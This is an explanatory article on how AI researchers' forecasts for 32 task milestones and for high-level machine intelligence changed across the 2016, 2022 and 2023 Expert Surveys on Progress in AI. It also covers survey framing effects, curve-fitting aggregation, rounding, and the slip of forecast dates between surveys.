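# How AI researchers' forecasts for specific milestones changed between the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys

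## The three surveys and their milestone questions

In the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), published AI researchers estimate when AI will reach particular milestones. AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, ran the survey with collaborators in 2016, 2022 and 2023. A milestone can be a task, such as folding laundry or proving a publishable theorem, or an occupation, such as truck driving. Researchers in all three editions forecast the same 32 tasks, described in almost the same words, which makes their forecasts comparable across years.

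Most of the task forecasts moved later between 2016 and 2022, even though large language models went from a research curiosity to working products in those years. Then, in little more than a year, most moved earlier. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), the journal paper on the two later surveys, compares the 2016 and 2022 forecasts for 18 tasks and finds that 15 moved later and 3 earlier. It also compares the 2022 and 2023 forecasts for all 32 tasks and finds that 21 moved earlier and 11 later.

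Respondents in 2016 forecast all 32 tasks, but the later comparison covers only 18, presumably because it started from the original paper's main chart. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) limited that chart to the 18 tasks they could describe accurately with a short label. Grace (2017) announced the results for the other 14 a few months later on AI Impacts' website.

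Respondents also forecast when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive, meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 survey. Although the HLMI forecast moved by only one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, forecasts for many individual tasks moved later over that period.

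### Who answered, and when

For the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at either of two leading machine learning conferences, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (then NIPS, now NeurIPS) and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Of these researchers, 352 responded.

The 2022 survey went to a random half of the researchers who had published at the same two conferences in 2021, while the other half received a different survey. The field had grown so much that this half was still far larger than the entire 2016 mailing list. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports that about 4,271 people were contacted and 738 responded, some only partially. Of those, 536 reached the end.

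In 2023 the organisers expanded the survey from two publication venues to six. They added two general AI conferences (AAAI and IJCAI), the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, and invited every 2022 author whose address they could find. A small pilot showed that a $50 reward raised the response rate, so they offered it to everyone. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that 18,459 of the 20,066 addresses worked and 2,778 people responded. The main invitations went out on 15 October and the survey closed on 24 October, so most respondents had nine days to complete it.

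| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey period | 3 May to 28 June | 12 June to 3 August | 5 to 24 October |
| Authors invited from | NIPS, ICML | NeurIPS, ICML | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI, JMLR |
| Publication year | 2015 | 2021 | 2022 |
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |

The published forecasts come from three separate samples, so a change between surveys can reflect different respondents as well as changed minds. The wider recruitment in 2023 seems to have made little difference to the answers. In 2022, AI Impacts gave anyone who had taken an earlier survey the same questions again, instead of a new random set, so that it could compare the same people's answers over time.

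Baobao Zhang and colleagues also ran a survey in 2019, but it does not fit this series because they reworded many questions, including the definition of HLMI. Answers to this kind of question depend heavily on wording.

Several major AI systems were released between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, almost four months after the 2022 survey closed, and GPT-4 in March 2023, about seven months before the next survey opened. In the preprint of the 2023 results, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) also list the year's launches of Google's Bard, Bing's AI chat and the first two versions of Anthropic's Claude, along with two widely signed open letters on AI safety and the first serious moves towards regulation. Respondents in 2022 had seen large language models but not ChatGPT, whereas nearly all AI researchers would have seen it by October 2023. ChatGPT is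 therefore an obvious possible cause of the shift towards earlier dates, but timing alone cannot separate its effect from that of the other events in those months.

### The tasks

The 32 repeated tasks range from party tricks to things that would upend a profession. Grouped by kind, they are:

| Kind | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Language and speech | Translate a newly discovered language from a single bilingual text; translate speech in a new language after learning from subtitled films; translate text as well as a fluent amateur; handle telephone banking; transcribe noisy, accented speech; read text aloud like a voice actor |
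| Vision | Sort images of unfamiliar objects into classes; recognise an object seen once; construct a video of a scene from a new angle |
| Mathematics and physics | Prove publishable theorems; match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a contest for undergraduates; work out the physical laws of a virtual world |
| Games | Beat the best Go players after a human-sized number of practice games; beat the best StarCraft II players from video of the screen; play a random new computer game at novice level; beat the best Angry Birds players; beat professional testers at all Atari games; beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes' play; win the World Series of Poker; explain a machine's moves to a layman |
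| Robotics | Fold laundry; win a 5 km city race on two legs; assemble any LEGO set |
| Programming | Learn to sort very long lists; write simple Python code from a specification and examples |
| Answering, writing and music | Answer factoid questions; answer open-ended factual questions; answer questions with no settled answer; write a good high-school history essay; write a Top 40 song; fake a new song by a given artist; write a bestseller |

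The tasks' full descriptions define success in very different ways. For the laundry task, a system must "fold laundry as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee." For poker, it must "play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker." The theorem task requires it to "routinely and autonomously prove mathematical theorems that are publishable in top mathematics journals today", and to come up with the theorems itself. Listeners must be unable to tell the fake song from a new song by, say, Taylor Swift.

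Some of the tasks make sense only in the context of 2016. The Go task, for example, limits how much the machine can practice, because DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, two months before the first survey opened. According to a note below the task, AlphaGo probably played a hundred million games against itself, compared with perhaps 50,000 games in Lee's lifetime.

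Respondents forecast when each task would become *feasible*, meaning that at least one of the "best resourced labs" could get it working in under a year if it chose to. They had to ignore whether any lab would choose to. A task can therefore be feasible before anybody has done it, and it can stay undone for years if nobody cares enough to build the system, as may be the case for a robot that can assemble any LEGO set. The definition also leaves out cost and commercial use, so a forecast of 2030 for telephone banking is not a prediction that banks will have replaced their operators by then.

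The test for occupations was stricter. An occupation counted as fully automatable only once unaided machines could do it "better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were again asked to consider feasibility, not adoption. Every edition included the same four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher). Only some respondents saw this block of questions, which ended with one about the automation of all human labour. That final question received 97 responses in 2016, 202 in 2022 and 774 in 2023.

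### How many people stand behind each forecast

Each respondent received a random four of the 32 tasks, to keep the questionnaire to about 15 minutes. The number of people who forecast any single task is therefore much smaller than the total sample size.

In 2023 each task drew around 250 answers. For 2016, Grace and colleagues published counts ranging from 24, for StarCraft II, to 52, for the physical laws of a virtual world, with an average of about 38. Laundry folding had 30 and theorem proving 31. The 2022 survey lies in between. If its respondents took four tasks each, as in the other years, 738 of them would give about 92 answers per task, and the 536 who finished would give 67. Any comparison with 2016 therefore relies on a few dozen answers per task, and a few unusual ones could shift the 2016 result noticeably.

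### What stayed the same and what changed

When Grace and colleagues repeated the survey, they kept all the original tasks, "regardless of whether the authors would judge them to be already achieved". This keeps the surveys comparable, but it also means that some respondents had to estimate how many years remained until AI could do a task that a lab could arguably already do.

The wording of the milestone questions barely changed between 2016 and 2022. AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* and the questionnaire it used in 2022 show small differences in the background notes. The 2016 note on the Atari task describes games that "have posed problems" for deep Q-networks, an early method for learning to play from the screen, while the 2022 note describes games that "initially posed problems". The note on sorting long lists refers to the limits of Neural Turing Machines in general in 2016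 and of "the original" Neural Turing Machines in 2022, and neither edit changes the task itself.

Other notes had become outdated. In October 2023, respondents could still read in the note on recognising an object from one picture that deep networks "currently" often need hundreds of examples, with references to papers from 2015 and 2016. It is hard to know whether this led anyone to forecast a later date. Any effect would have applied to both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, so it is a poor explanation for the change between them.

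The 2023 edition also had seven new tasks:

- solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics
- installing the electrical wiring in a new house
- fine-tuning an open-source language model
- finding and patching a security flaw in a widely used open-source project
- replicating a machine learning paper
- carrying out a machine learning study and writing it up to conference standard
- building a website that can take payments

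All seven descriptions specify that the machine gets no further human input after receiving its instructions, a condition that few of the older tasks state explicitly. The seven tasks reflect what researchers were wondering about in 2023. There are no earlier forecasts for them, so they can't show whether researchers changed their views, and they aren't included in the count of 21 tasks that moved earlier and 11 that moved later.

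### Two ways of asking the same thing

Each forecast consists of three pairs of a year and a probability, which the surveys collected in two ways. In the *fixed-probabilities framing*, respondents estimated how many years it would take for a milestone, such as laundry folding, to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. In the *fixed-years framing*, they estimated the probability that the milestone would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. (The 2017 paper gives the middle interval as 25 years, but the questionnaire has 20.) In 2022 and 2023, the software randomly assigned half the respondents to each framing and kept them on it throughout.

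The median answers from 2016 suggest that the two forms of the question elicit different forecasts, although in principle they measure the same belief. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) lists these medians for every task. People asked to supply years for the laundry task gave it an even chance of being feasible in 5.5 years. People given fixed years and asked for probabilities gave it a 55% chance within ten years, which puts the even chance closer to a decade away. The fixed-years form regularly produced later dates in all three surveys, and the published forecasts combine answers from both forms.

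The forms also differ in whether respondents can indicate that AI can already do a task. Someone who thinks a machine can fold laundry today can write zero years on the fixed-probabilities form. On the fixed-years form, that person can write at most 100% within ten years, the same answer that someone certain it will take nine years would give.

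## How answers become a forecast date, and what counts as a move

A published forecast date, such as 2047 for HLMI, summarises hundreds of people's answers to two forms of a question. The organisers used nearly the same method in all three surveys, which makes the results easier to compare. But other reasonable methods can turn the same answers into a date several years earlier or later.

### From three answers to one curve

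Each respondent's answers give three points on a graph of probability against time, but the two forms of the question produce different points. One person might give laundry folding a 50% chance within 6 years and a 90% chance within 14, while another gives it a 30% chance within 10 years and a 60% chance within 20. Their answers don't include the first person's probability for year 10 or the year when the second person's probability reaches 50%.

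To combine the answers, the organisers fit a gamma distribution, a standard type of curve for waiting times, to each person's three points. The curve starts at 0% on the day of the survey and climbs towards 100%. Its height at any year is an estimate of the probability the person would have given that the task will be feasible by then.

Two numbers, the *scale* and the *shape*, determine the curve. The scale stretches it over more or fewer years, and the shape sets how the chance builds up. With a shape of 1, a milestone that hasn't been reached has the same chance of being reached each year. With a shape of 4, the wait is like waiting for four breakthroughs in a row, each with a constant chance per year, so success is unlikely at first and becomes more likely later.

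As Grace and colleagues explain in their paper on the 2016 survey, they choose the scale and shape by least squares. If a person gives probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ for years t₁, t₂ and t₃, and F(t) is the height of the curve at year t, the best curve is the one that minimises

(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))².

They then average the heights of everyone's curves at each future year to get a single curve for the group. The aggregate forecast is the year when this curve reaches 50%.

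Before fitting curves to the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues dropped 555 of 17,793 milestone answers because the probabilities fell as the years went on. The chance that something has happened *by* a given date can't fall as the date gets later. They also dropped 117 answers whose three probabilities added up to 100%, from people who had made the first mistake elsewhere. These people had presumably thought they had to divide 100% between three dates. When someone gave a calendar year instead of a number of years, the organisers converted it, so 2033 became 10. They replaced "never" with 100 million years, and found that the exact number made no difference to the results.

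### An example with three researchers

Suppose that three invented researchers, Ana, Ben and Carla, forecast the same task. Carla is the sceptic.

| | 10% chance within | 50% chance within | 90% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 years | 6 years | 14 years |
| Ben | 3 years | 9 years | 21 years |
| Carla | 20 years | 60 years | 140 years |

The median answer is Ben's, 9 years. To get the aggregate forecast, we need the three curves. A gamma curve with a shape of about 2 comes within about one percentage point of every answer in the table, and it gives these probabilities:

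| Years from the survey | Ana | Ben | Carla | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 24% | 1% | 22% |
| 9 | 72% | 50% | 3% | 41% |
| 11.5 | 83% | 63% | 4% | 50% |
| 20 | 98% | 89% | 11% | 66% |
| 60 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 83% |

The average reaches 50% after about 11.5 years, two and a half years later than the median answer. After nine years Ben is at 50% and Ana is well above it, but Carla is only at 3%, which brings the average down to 41%. If Carla had been less sceptical and answered 4, 12 and 28 years, the aggregate forecast would have been 8.6 years, almost three years sooner, while the median answer would still have been 9 years.

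Carla's effect on the aggregate is limited. If she answered "never", her curve would stay at zero and the aggregate would rise only to about 12 years. A simple average of the three 50% years is already 25 years with her original answers, and it would rise to 33 million years if "never" were entered as 100 million years.

Some real answers are just as extreme. Tom Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 data in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024) and listed the raw answers for HLMI. Among people who used the fixed-probabilities form, the median answer for a 50% chance was 20 years and the mean was 1,310 years. For the automation of all occupations, the median was 70 years and the mean was about 784,000 years. Averaging probabilities instead of years keeps a few such answers from dominating the result.

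### Why the two summaries don't mix

Both summaries are in use, and it is easy to mix figures from the two without noticing. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the writer Scott Alexander lists median answers for all 32 tasks in 2016 and 2022. The 2022 median answer for proving publishable theorems was 2037, or 15 years away. In the preprint on the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues give an aggregate forecast of 22 years for the same task, which points to 2045.

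The seven extra years come from a change in how the answers were summarized, rather than from researchers becoming much more pessimistic about AI mathematics in the year ChatGPT came out. Grace and colleagues compared the 50% answers that people gave on the fixed-probabilities form in 2022 and 2023, using an average that leaves out the most extreme ones. For theorems, the two surveys differed by 0.08 years, or about a month, although with a wide margin of error.

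The 2016 results show how unpredictable the gap between the two can be. This table sets the median answers that Alexander lists beside the aggregate forecasts in the original paper by Grace and colleagues:

| Task | Median answer, 2016 | Aggregate forecast, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Prove publishable theorems | 50 years | 43.4 years |
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 35 years | 33.8 years |
| Write a bestseller | 30 years | 33 years |
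| Beat the best Go players after human-sized practice | 8.5 years | 17.6 years |
| Transcribe noisy, accented speech | 10 years | 7.8 years |
| Write a good history essay | 7 years | 9.6 years |
| Fold laundry | 5.5 years | 5.6 years |

No fixed correction would convert the median answers into the aggregate forecasts. For Go, the aggregate forecast is twice as far away as the median answer, while for theorems it is more than six years closer. Outliers can move the aggregate forecast in either direction. When most people expect a long wait, a few optimists who assign high probabilities to early dates can make the average curve reach 50% sooner.

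The aggregate forecast includes people who answered either form of the question, but the median answer includes only those who answered the fixed-probabilities form, because only they were asked for a 50% year.

Median answers also tend to be round numbers, because people like to give them. In Alexander's list, the 2016 median was exactly ten years for 15 of the 32 tasks, and the 2022 median was exactly five years for 16 of them. A median like this can stay the same while many people change their forecasts slightly, then drop by five years when a few more of them choose 5 over 10. The aggregate forecast moves more smoothly because every answer affects it a little.

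### How much the form of the question matters

In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues found that the aggregate forecast for HLMI was 17 years away among people who used the fixed-probabilities form and 34 years away among people who used the fixed-years form. The combined forecast was 24 years. The 17-year gap between the forms is larger than the 13-year drop in the forecast HLMI date between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

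Curve fitting isn't to blame, because the raw answers show the same thing. In Adamczewski's tables, the median person asked for a year gave HLMI a 50% chance within 20 years. The median person asked about 20 years gave it only 30%, and the median didn't reach 50% until the question about 40 years. (The fixed-years form asks about 40 years for HLMI and 50 for everything else, because of a slip in 2016 that the organisers kept for consistency.)

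The fixed-years form also produces later dates for narrower milestones. On that form, the median answer for the automation of retail sales jobs was a 50% chance by 2043. On the fixed-probabilities form, about 85% of respondents put the 50% point in 2043 or earlier. Alexander gives another example from the 32 tasks in the 2016 survey, which is sorting images of unfamiliar objects. Respondents asked for a year expected a 50% chance by about 2020, while those asked about 2026 put the chance by then at 50%.

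Nobody knows which form gives better forecasts. When Grace and colleagues analysed the 2016 survey, they looked for guidance in the research on forecasting, found no clear answer and averaged the two. That seems sensible, but it means a combined forecast such as 24 years falls between quite different answers from two groups.

The effect of question form on changes between surveys cancels out if half the respondents get each form every time and the form affects their answers equally every time. Respondents to the 2023 HLMI question were split almost evenly, with 875 on one form and 837 on the other. The 2016 survey had only about 38 answers per task, so chance could have split them unevenly and moved a task's forecast earlier or later without any difference in opinion.

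### How much the curve and the averaging matter

A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass through all three of a respondent's answers. Adamczewski found that the typical fit was acceptable but more than 15% were extremely poor. In those cases the curve tended to match two answers closely and fit the third badly. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%, which cut the chance of it not happening by then from 10% to about 0.02%.

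Least squares allows this because it treats a gap of five percentage points the same everywhere. But a gap that means little near 50% can be the difference between real doubt and near certainty when the probability is close to 100%. Adamczewski therefore tried log loss, which penalises misses near 0% and 100% more heavily, then other standard families of curves, and finally flexible curves that pass exactly through all three points.

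None of these changes made much difference to the aggregate. He doesn't fully understand why, but suggests that most of the original fits were good enough. It probably also helps that when the curve did not fit one answer, that answer was always the 10% or 90% point, never the 50% one. A forecast date depends on the middle of the average curve, so the choice of a gamma distribution is not a serious worry here.

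Adamczewski compared the usual mean of the fitted curves with their median, which uses the middle person's probability at each year. (This differs from the median answer, which involves no curves and only one form of the question.) In the early years the median probability is lower than the mean, because most people give the milestone little chance while a few give it a high one. In later years the median is higher, because most people are nearly certain by then while a few still give lower probabilities, which reduce the mean. This pattern appeared for HLMI, for the automation of all labour and for all four occupations.

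His preferred analysis uses the median and pools the HLMI answers with those about automating all occupations. It gives a 20% chance by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103. The usual method, applied to HLMI alone, gives 2031, 2047 and 2110. Much of the 26-year difference at 50% probably comes from the pooling, since in his calculation the usual method puts the automation of all occupations at 2110. He recommends the median only weakly and rates his confidence that it is an improvement as "very low".

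One argument against the mean is that it barely changes when one forecast goes from unlikely to extremely unlikely. If one person says 10% and another says 1%, the mean is 5.5%. If the second person says 0.1% instead, the mean falls only to about 5%. Some statisticians prefer to use the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 3.2% in the first case and 1.0% in the second.

Adamczewski couldn't apply that method directly because many respondents' curves reach 0% or 100%, and a single such curve can override everyone else's. When he capped the extreme probabilities to avoid this, he found that the ordinary mean behaves roughly as if nobody could go below 10% or above 90%. The more one trusts a researcher who is 99.9% sure about the year 2040, the more this looks like a flaw. Some distrust of such confidence seems fair, since the answers shift so much with the form of the question.

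He tested only HLMI, the automation of all labour and the four occupations, so his results apply to the 32 tasks only by analogy. They still matter for comparisons between surveys, because an aggregate forecast can move either when the typical researcher changes their mind or when the next sample contains more people like Carla. In the example, replacing her with a moderate moved the aggregate from 11.5 years to 8.6, although Ana's and Ben's answers stayed the same.

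The 2022 forecast for HLMI was originally 2059, but small changes to the code and better data cleaning later shifted it to 2060, according to the 2023 preprint by Grace and colleagues. The HLMI date also moved by only one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so a move of that size should not be read as a change of opinion.

### Dates and horizons

Respondents think in years from now, while readers of the results mostly see calendar years. The two are linked by simple addition:

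forecast date = survey year + horizon

Between two surveys, the date shift equals the horizon shift plus the time that has passed, which is about six years from 2016 to 2022 and about 1.2 years from 2022 to 2023. If researchers say "ten years" in both 2016 and 2022, the horizon hasn't changed, but the forecast date has moved from 2026 to 2032. To keep the date at 2026, they would have had to say "four years" in 2022.

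The same change can look large or small depending on whether it is measured in years remaining or by forecast date. When AI Impacts first published the 2022 results, it described the timeline for HLMI as about eight years shorter, since the horizon had fallen from 45 years to 37. The forecast date had moved only two years, from 2061 to 2059, because the other six years had passed between the surveys.

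Sometimes researchers forecast a shorter wait for a milestone, but the forecast date still moves later. The median answer for transcribing noisy, accented speech was ten years in 2016 and five years in 2022. The wait fell by five years, but six years had passed between the surveys, so the forecast date moved from 2026 to 2027.

In the extreme case, the horizon never shrinks. Alexander connects this with Platt's Law, Charles Platt's observation that people always seem to forecast transformative AI about 30 years ahead. Alexander suspects that some survey answers work similarly. A researcher with no detailed model of a problem may choose a number of years to express "hard but not hopeless", and would choose the same number in 2016 and 2022. Forecast dates would then slip by a year every year, regardless of progress.

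### When a later date is reasonable

Alexander contrasts Platt's Law with an ideal world in which people name the same date whenever they answer, unless they learn something new. But seeing that a task is still undone after six years is new information. A forecaster who gave it a 50% chance within five years has to move the date later, by an amount that depends on how they expected the probability to build up over time.

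A forecaster might think a task has the same chance of being achieved in each year until it happens, and an even chance of being achieved within five years. This is a gamma curve with a shape of 1. If six years pass without success, the forecaster still sees an even chance of success within the next five years, because the past six years have no bearing on the next one. The forecast date therefore moves six years, from year 5 to year 11, even though the forecaster has made no mistake.

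A second forecaster also expects an even chance within five years but uses a curve with a shape of 4, as if the task needed four breakthroughs in a row. That curve gives a 64% chance of success by year 6. If the task hasn't arrived by then, the new 50% point is when the original curve reaches 82% (64% plus half of the remaining 36%), after about 7.8 years. The date slips by 2.8 years, but the horizon shrinks from five years to under two because some of the breakthroughs have probably happened by then.

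A third forecaster suspects that the task is either fairly easy or very hard but can't tell which. A gamma curve with a shape of 0.5 represents this belief, with a high chance of success at the start and a long tail. Each year without success makes "very hard" more likely. After six such years, the 50% point has moved from year 5 to year 15.8. The forecast date is 10.8 years later, and the horizon has nearly doubled, from 5 years to 9.8.

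| Forecaster's view | Shape | Reasonable slip after 6 years without success | Reasonable slip after 1.2 years without success |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task needs several breakthroughs in a row | 4 | 2.8 years | 0.04 years |
| The chance is the same every year | 1 | 6 years | 1.2 years |
| The task is either easy or very hard | 0.5 | 10.8 years | 3.8 years |

All three start with the same five-year forecast and update correctly on the same fact, so a forecast date that moves later between two surveys does not by itself show that researchers were stubborn or careless. For the group as a whole, the reasonable slip will often lie somewhere in the middle. If Ana, Ben and Carla see six years pass without the task being done and learn nothing else, the median answer slips from 9 to 12 years after the original survey, and the aggregate forecast slips from 11.5 to 14.3.

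Alexander found that the typical median answer slipped by three years between 2016 and 2022, which he described as halfway between the ideal and Platt's Law. But for a task still undone in 2022, the second forecaster's curve implies a slip of about three years.

That defence is limited because researchers in 2022 didn't just know that a task was unfinished. They had also watched six years of progress in AI, and good progress on a task should move its forecast date earlier. The slips in the table apply only when there is no news of such progress.

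The calculation also applies only to tasks that AI could not yet do. For a task that AI could already do in 2022, the correct horizon was zero, and any later date was a mistake. These cases ought to be common if the original forecasts were sound. The second forecaster gives each five-year task a 64% chance of being done by year 6, so out of 32 such tasks, AI should already be able to do about 20, and only about 12 should still have forecast dates that could move later.

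## What moved between 2016 and 2022

Between 2016 and 2022, the median forecast date moved later for 27 of the 32 tasks and earlier for five. The median shift was three years later, but the mean was only about one year later because three of the five forecasts that moved earlier did so by 14 years or more. Without those three tasks, the mean shift is 3.3 years later.

Even so, horizons became shorter for 25 tasks, stayed the same for five and became longer for only two, Go and poker.

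The table lists the tasks by how their forecasts moved, from the largest move earlier to the largest move later. The answers are medians from the fixed-probabilities form, in years after the survey, with the forecast date in brackets.

| Task | 2016 answer | 2022 answer | Date shift (years) | Horizon shift (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prove publishable theorems | 50 (2066) | 15 (2037) | 29 earlier | 35 shorter |
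| Match the best Putnam entrants | 35 (2051) | 5 (2027) | 24 earlier | 30 shorter |
| Write a bestseller | 30 (2046) | 10 (2032) | 14 earlier | 20 shorter |
| Translate a newly discovered language | 20 (2036) | 10 (2032) | 4 earlier | 10 shorter |
| Write simple Python code | 10 (2026) | 3 (2025) | 1 earlier | 7 shorter |
| Construct a video from a new angle | 10 (2026) | 5 (2027) | 1 later | 5 shorter |
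| Transcribe noisy, accented speech | 10 (2026) | 5 (2027) | 1 later | 5 shorter |
| Read text aloud like a voice actor | 10 (2026) | 5 (2027) | 1 later | 5 shorter |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 10 (2026) | 5 (2027) | 1 later | 5 shorter |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 10 (2026) | 5 (2027) | 1 later | 5 shorter |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | 10 (2026) | 5 (2027) | 1 later | 5 shorter |
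| Fake a new song by a given artist | 10 (2026) | 5 (2027) | 1 later | 5 shorter |
| Work out the physical laws of a virtual world | 10 (2026) | 5 (2027) | 1 later | 5 shorter |
| Translate speech after learning from subtitled films | 10 (2026) | 6 (2028) | 2 later | 4 shorter |
| Write a good history essay | 7 (2023) | 3 (2025) | 2 later | 4 shorter |
| Recognise an object seen once | 8 (2024) | 5 (2027) | 3 later | 3 shorter |
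| Write a Top 40 song | 10 (2026) | 7 (2029) | 3 later | 3 shorter |
| Translate text as well as a fluent amateur | 7 (2023) | 5 (2027) | 4 later | 2 shorter |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players | 5 (2021) | 3 (2025) | 4 later | 2 shorter |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 4 (2020) | 2 (2024) | 4 later | 2 shorter |
| Sort images of unfamiliar objects | 4.5 (2020.5) | 3 (2025) | 4.5 later | 1.5 shorter |
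| Handle telephone banking | 6 (2022) | 5 (2027) | 5 later | 1 shorter |
| Explain a machine's moves to a layman | 10 (2026) | 9 (2031) | 5 later | 1 shorter |
| Fold laundry | 5.5 (2021.5) | 5 (2027) | 5.5 later | 0.5 shorter |
| Answer factoid questions | 5 (2021) | 4.5 (2026.5) | 5.5 later | 0.5 shorter |
| Play a random new computer game | 10 (2026) | 10 (2032) | 6 later | none |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes | 5 (2021) | 5 (2027) | 6 later | none |
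| Win a 5 km city race on two legs | 10 (2026) | 10 (2032) | 6 later | none |
| Learn to sort very long lists | 5 (2021) | 5 (2027) | 6 later | none |
| Answer questions with no settled answer | 10 (2026) | 10 (2032) | 6 later | none |
| Beat the best Go players after human-sized practice | 8.5 (2024.5) | 10 (2032) | 7.5 later | 1.5 longer |
| Win the World Series of Poker | 3 (2019) | 5 (2027) | 8 later | 2 longer |

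The dates come from Alexander, with one correction. His 2016 dates match the medians AI Impacts published for every task except StarCraft, which he puts at 2020. AI Impacts gives five years, or 2021, as does Levermore (2023), who scored the 2016 forecasts for the research group Rethink Priorities. With the correction, the StarCraft forecast moves four years later instead of five, and the median shift for all tasks is still three years. The 2022 dates are harder to check because AI Impacts released the anonymised answers, but its page on that survey doesn't list the task medians.

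### Distant tasks moved earlier and near ones later

In 2016, only four tasks had a median forecast of more than ten years: proving theorems, matching the best Putnam entrants, writing a bestseller and translating a newly discovered language. The forecasts for all four had moved earlier by 2022. Of the 28 tasks with a median forecast of ten years or less, only the forecast for writing simple Python code moved earlier, and only by a year.

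The range of median forecasts across milestones narrowed from 3 to 50 years in 2016 to 2 to 15 years in 2022. Respondents in 2016 expected AI to match the best Putnam entrants almost 30 years after it could fold laundry. Respondents in 2022 expected it to do both in five years.

Some of this pattern is arithmetic. For eight tasks, the 2016 forecast date had already passed when the 2022 survey opened, so the new date had to be later whatever respondents thought. Poker, for example, had a forecast date of 2019, which would have moved three years later even if everyone in 2022 had answered "zero years". Telephone banking, at 2022, could only stay the same or move later. Of the 23 tasks whose dates could have moved earlier, 5 did and 18 moved later. The tilt towards later dates is real, but the overall count of 27 later and 5 earlier exaggerates it.

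Chance might also explain part of the large moves at the other end. Only 27 people forecast when AI would write a bestseller in the 2016 survey, and about half of them would have answered the form of the question used to calculate these medians. The median of such a small sample can be extreme by chance, and the median in the next survey will then probably be less extreme.

However, the other half of the 2016 respondents, who were asked for the chance of each milestone within a fixed number of years, also thought these tasks were far away. AI Impacts reports that their median chance of AI matching the best Putnam entrants within 50 years was only 50%, and for proving publishable theorems it was 40%. The median chances for writing a bestseller were 25% within 20 years and 62.5% within 50, and for translating a newly discovered language the median was 50% within 20 years. Two separate groups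 placed these tasks among the distant ones, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole change.

### Fives and tens

Of the 32 median answers, 19 were exactly five or ten years in 2016 and 22 were in 2022. Such round numbers limit how a forecast date can move.

The surveys are six years apart, so if the answers in both are multiples of five years, the predicted date must change. If respondents repeat their earlier number, the date moves six years later. Lowering the number by five moves the date one year later, and lowering it by ten moves the date four years earlier. Seventeen of the 32 shifts follow this pattern. Eight are exactly one year later, five are exactly six years later, and the other four are for the distant tasks whose dates moved earlier.

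All eight one-year slips come from a median answer that fell from ten years in 2016 to five in 2022, which moved the date from 2026 to 2027. Keeping the date at 2026 would have taken an answer of four years, which many people would round up to five. A one-year slip is therefore poor evidence that anyone changed their mind. If shifts of a year in either direction count as no change, 19 tasks moved later, four moved earlier and nine stayed about the same.

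Rounding also makes the six-year slips hard to interpret. Someone who rounds to the nearest five years would say "ten" for anything from 7.5 to 12.5 years. If they say "ten" in both surveys, the date they have in mind could have moved one to eleven years later. If they go from "ten" to "five", it could have moved anywhere from four years earlier to six years later.

The fixed-years answers help here, because they show differences that the round numbers hide. All 15 of the tasks with a ten-year median in 2016 look equally distant on the fixed-probabilities form. But the people on the other form, who gave the chance that each task would be feasible within ten years, split them into two groups:

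| Median chance within ten years, given in 2016 | Tasks | Median answers in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 65% | New-angle video, speech transcription, reading aloud, all Atari games, LEGO, Python code, open-ended questions, fake song | 3 years for Python code, 5 years for the other seven |
| 20% to 40% | Subtitled films, random new game, 5 km race, questions with no settled answer, Top 40 song, explaining moves, physical laws | 5, 6, 7, 9, 10, 10 and 10 years |

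In 2022, every task in the easier group had a median of five years or less, while in the harder group only the physical laws task did. Many of the distinctions respondents drew in 2022 therefore already existed in 2016, but were obscured because many respondents gave the same round number.

This weakens three of the five cases in which respondents seem to have repeated themselves. Forecasts for the random new game, the 5 km race and the questions with no settled answer all stayed at ten years. But in 2016, respondents given the fixed-years form put the chance of AI mastering the random game at only 25% within ten years and 50% within 20. By that measure it was 20 years away, so a ten-year answer in 2022 would be much shorter. The fixed-years form usually produces later dates, so 20 years may be too long. But that bias should affect easy and hard tasks alike, so it wouldn't explain why the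 two groups diverged as they did.

Go may be a similar case. Its median answer rose from 8.5 years to ten, though researchers may not have become more pessimistic. The 8.5-year figure may have understated how long researchers expected the task to take in 2016. The other half of that year's respondents gave it only a 10% chance within ten years and a 25% chance within 20.

### Platt's Law

Alexander attributes the slipping dates to the habitual 30-year forecast behind Platt's Law, which he sees as a social convenience as much as a belief. Thirty years is far enough away that nobody will ask which current line of research will lead there, but close enough to interest the listener. The forecaster will also probably have retired before anyone can check.

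Alexander applies the same idea to shorter forecasts. If respondents say "six years" in both surveys, they mean 2022 in the first and 2028 in the second. If the task then becomes feasible in 2023, the 2016 respondents look like much better forecasters than the 2022 respondents, although both groups reasoned in the same way.

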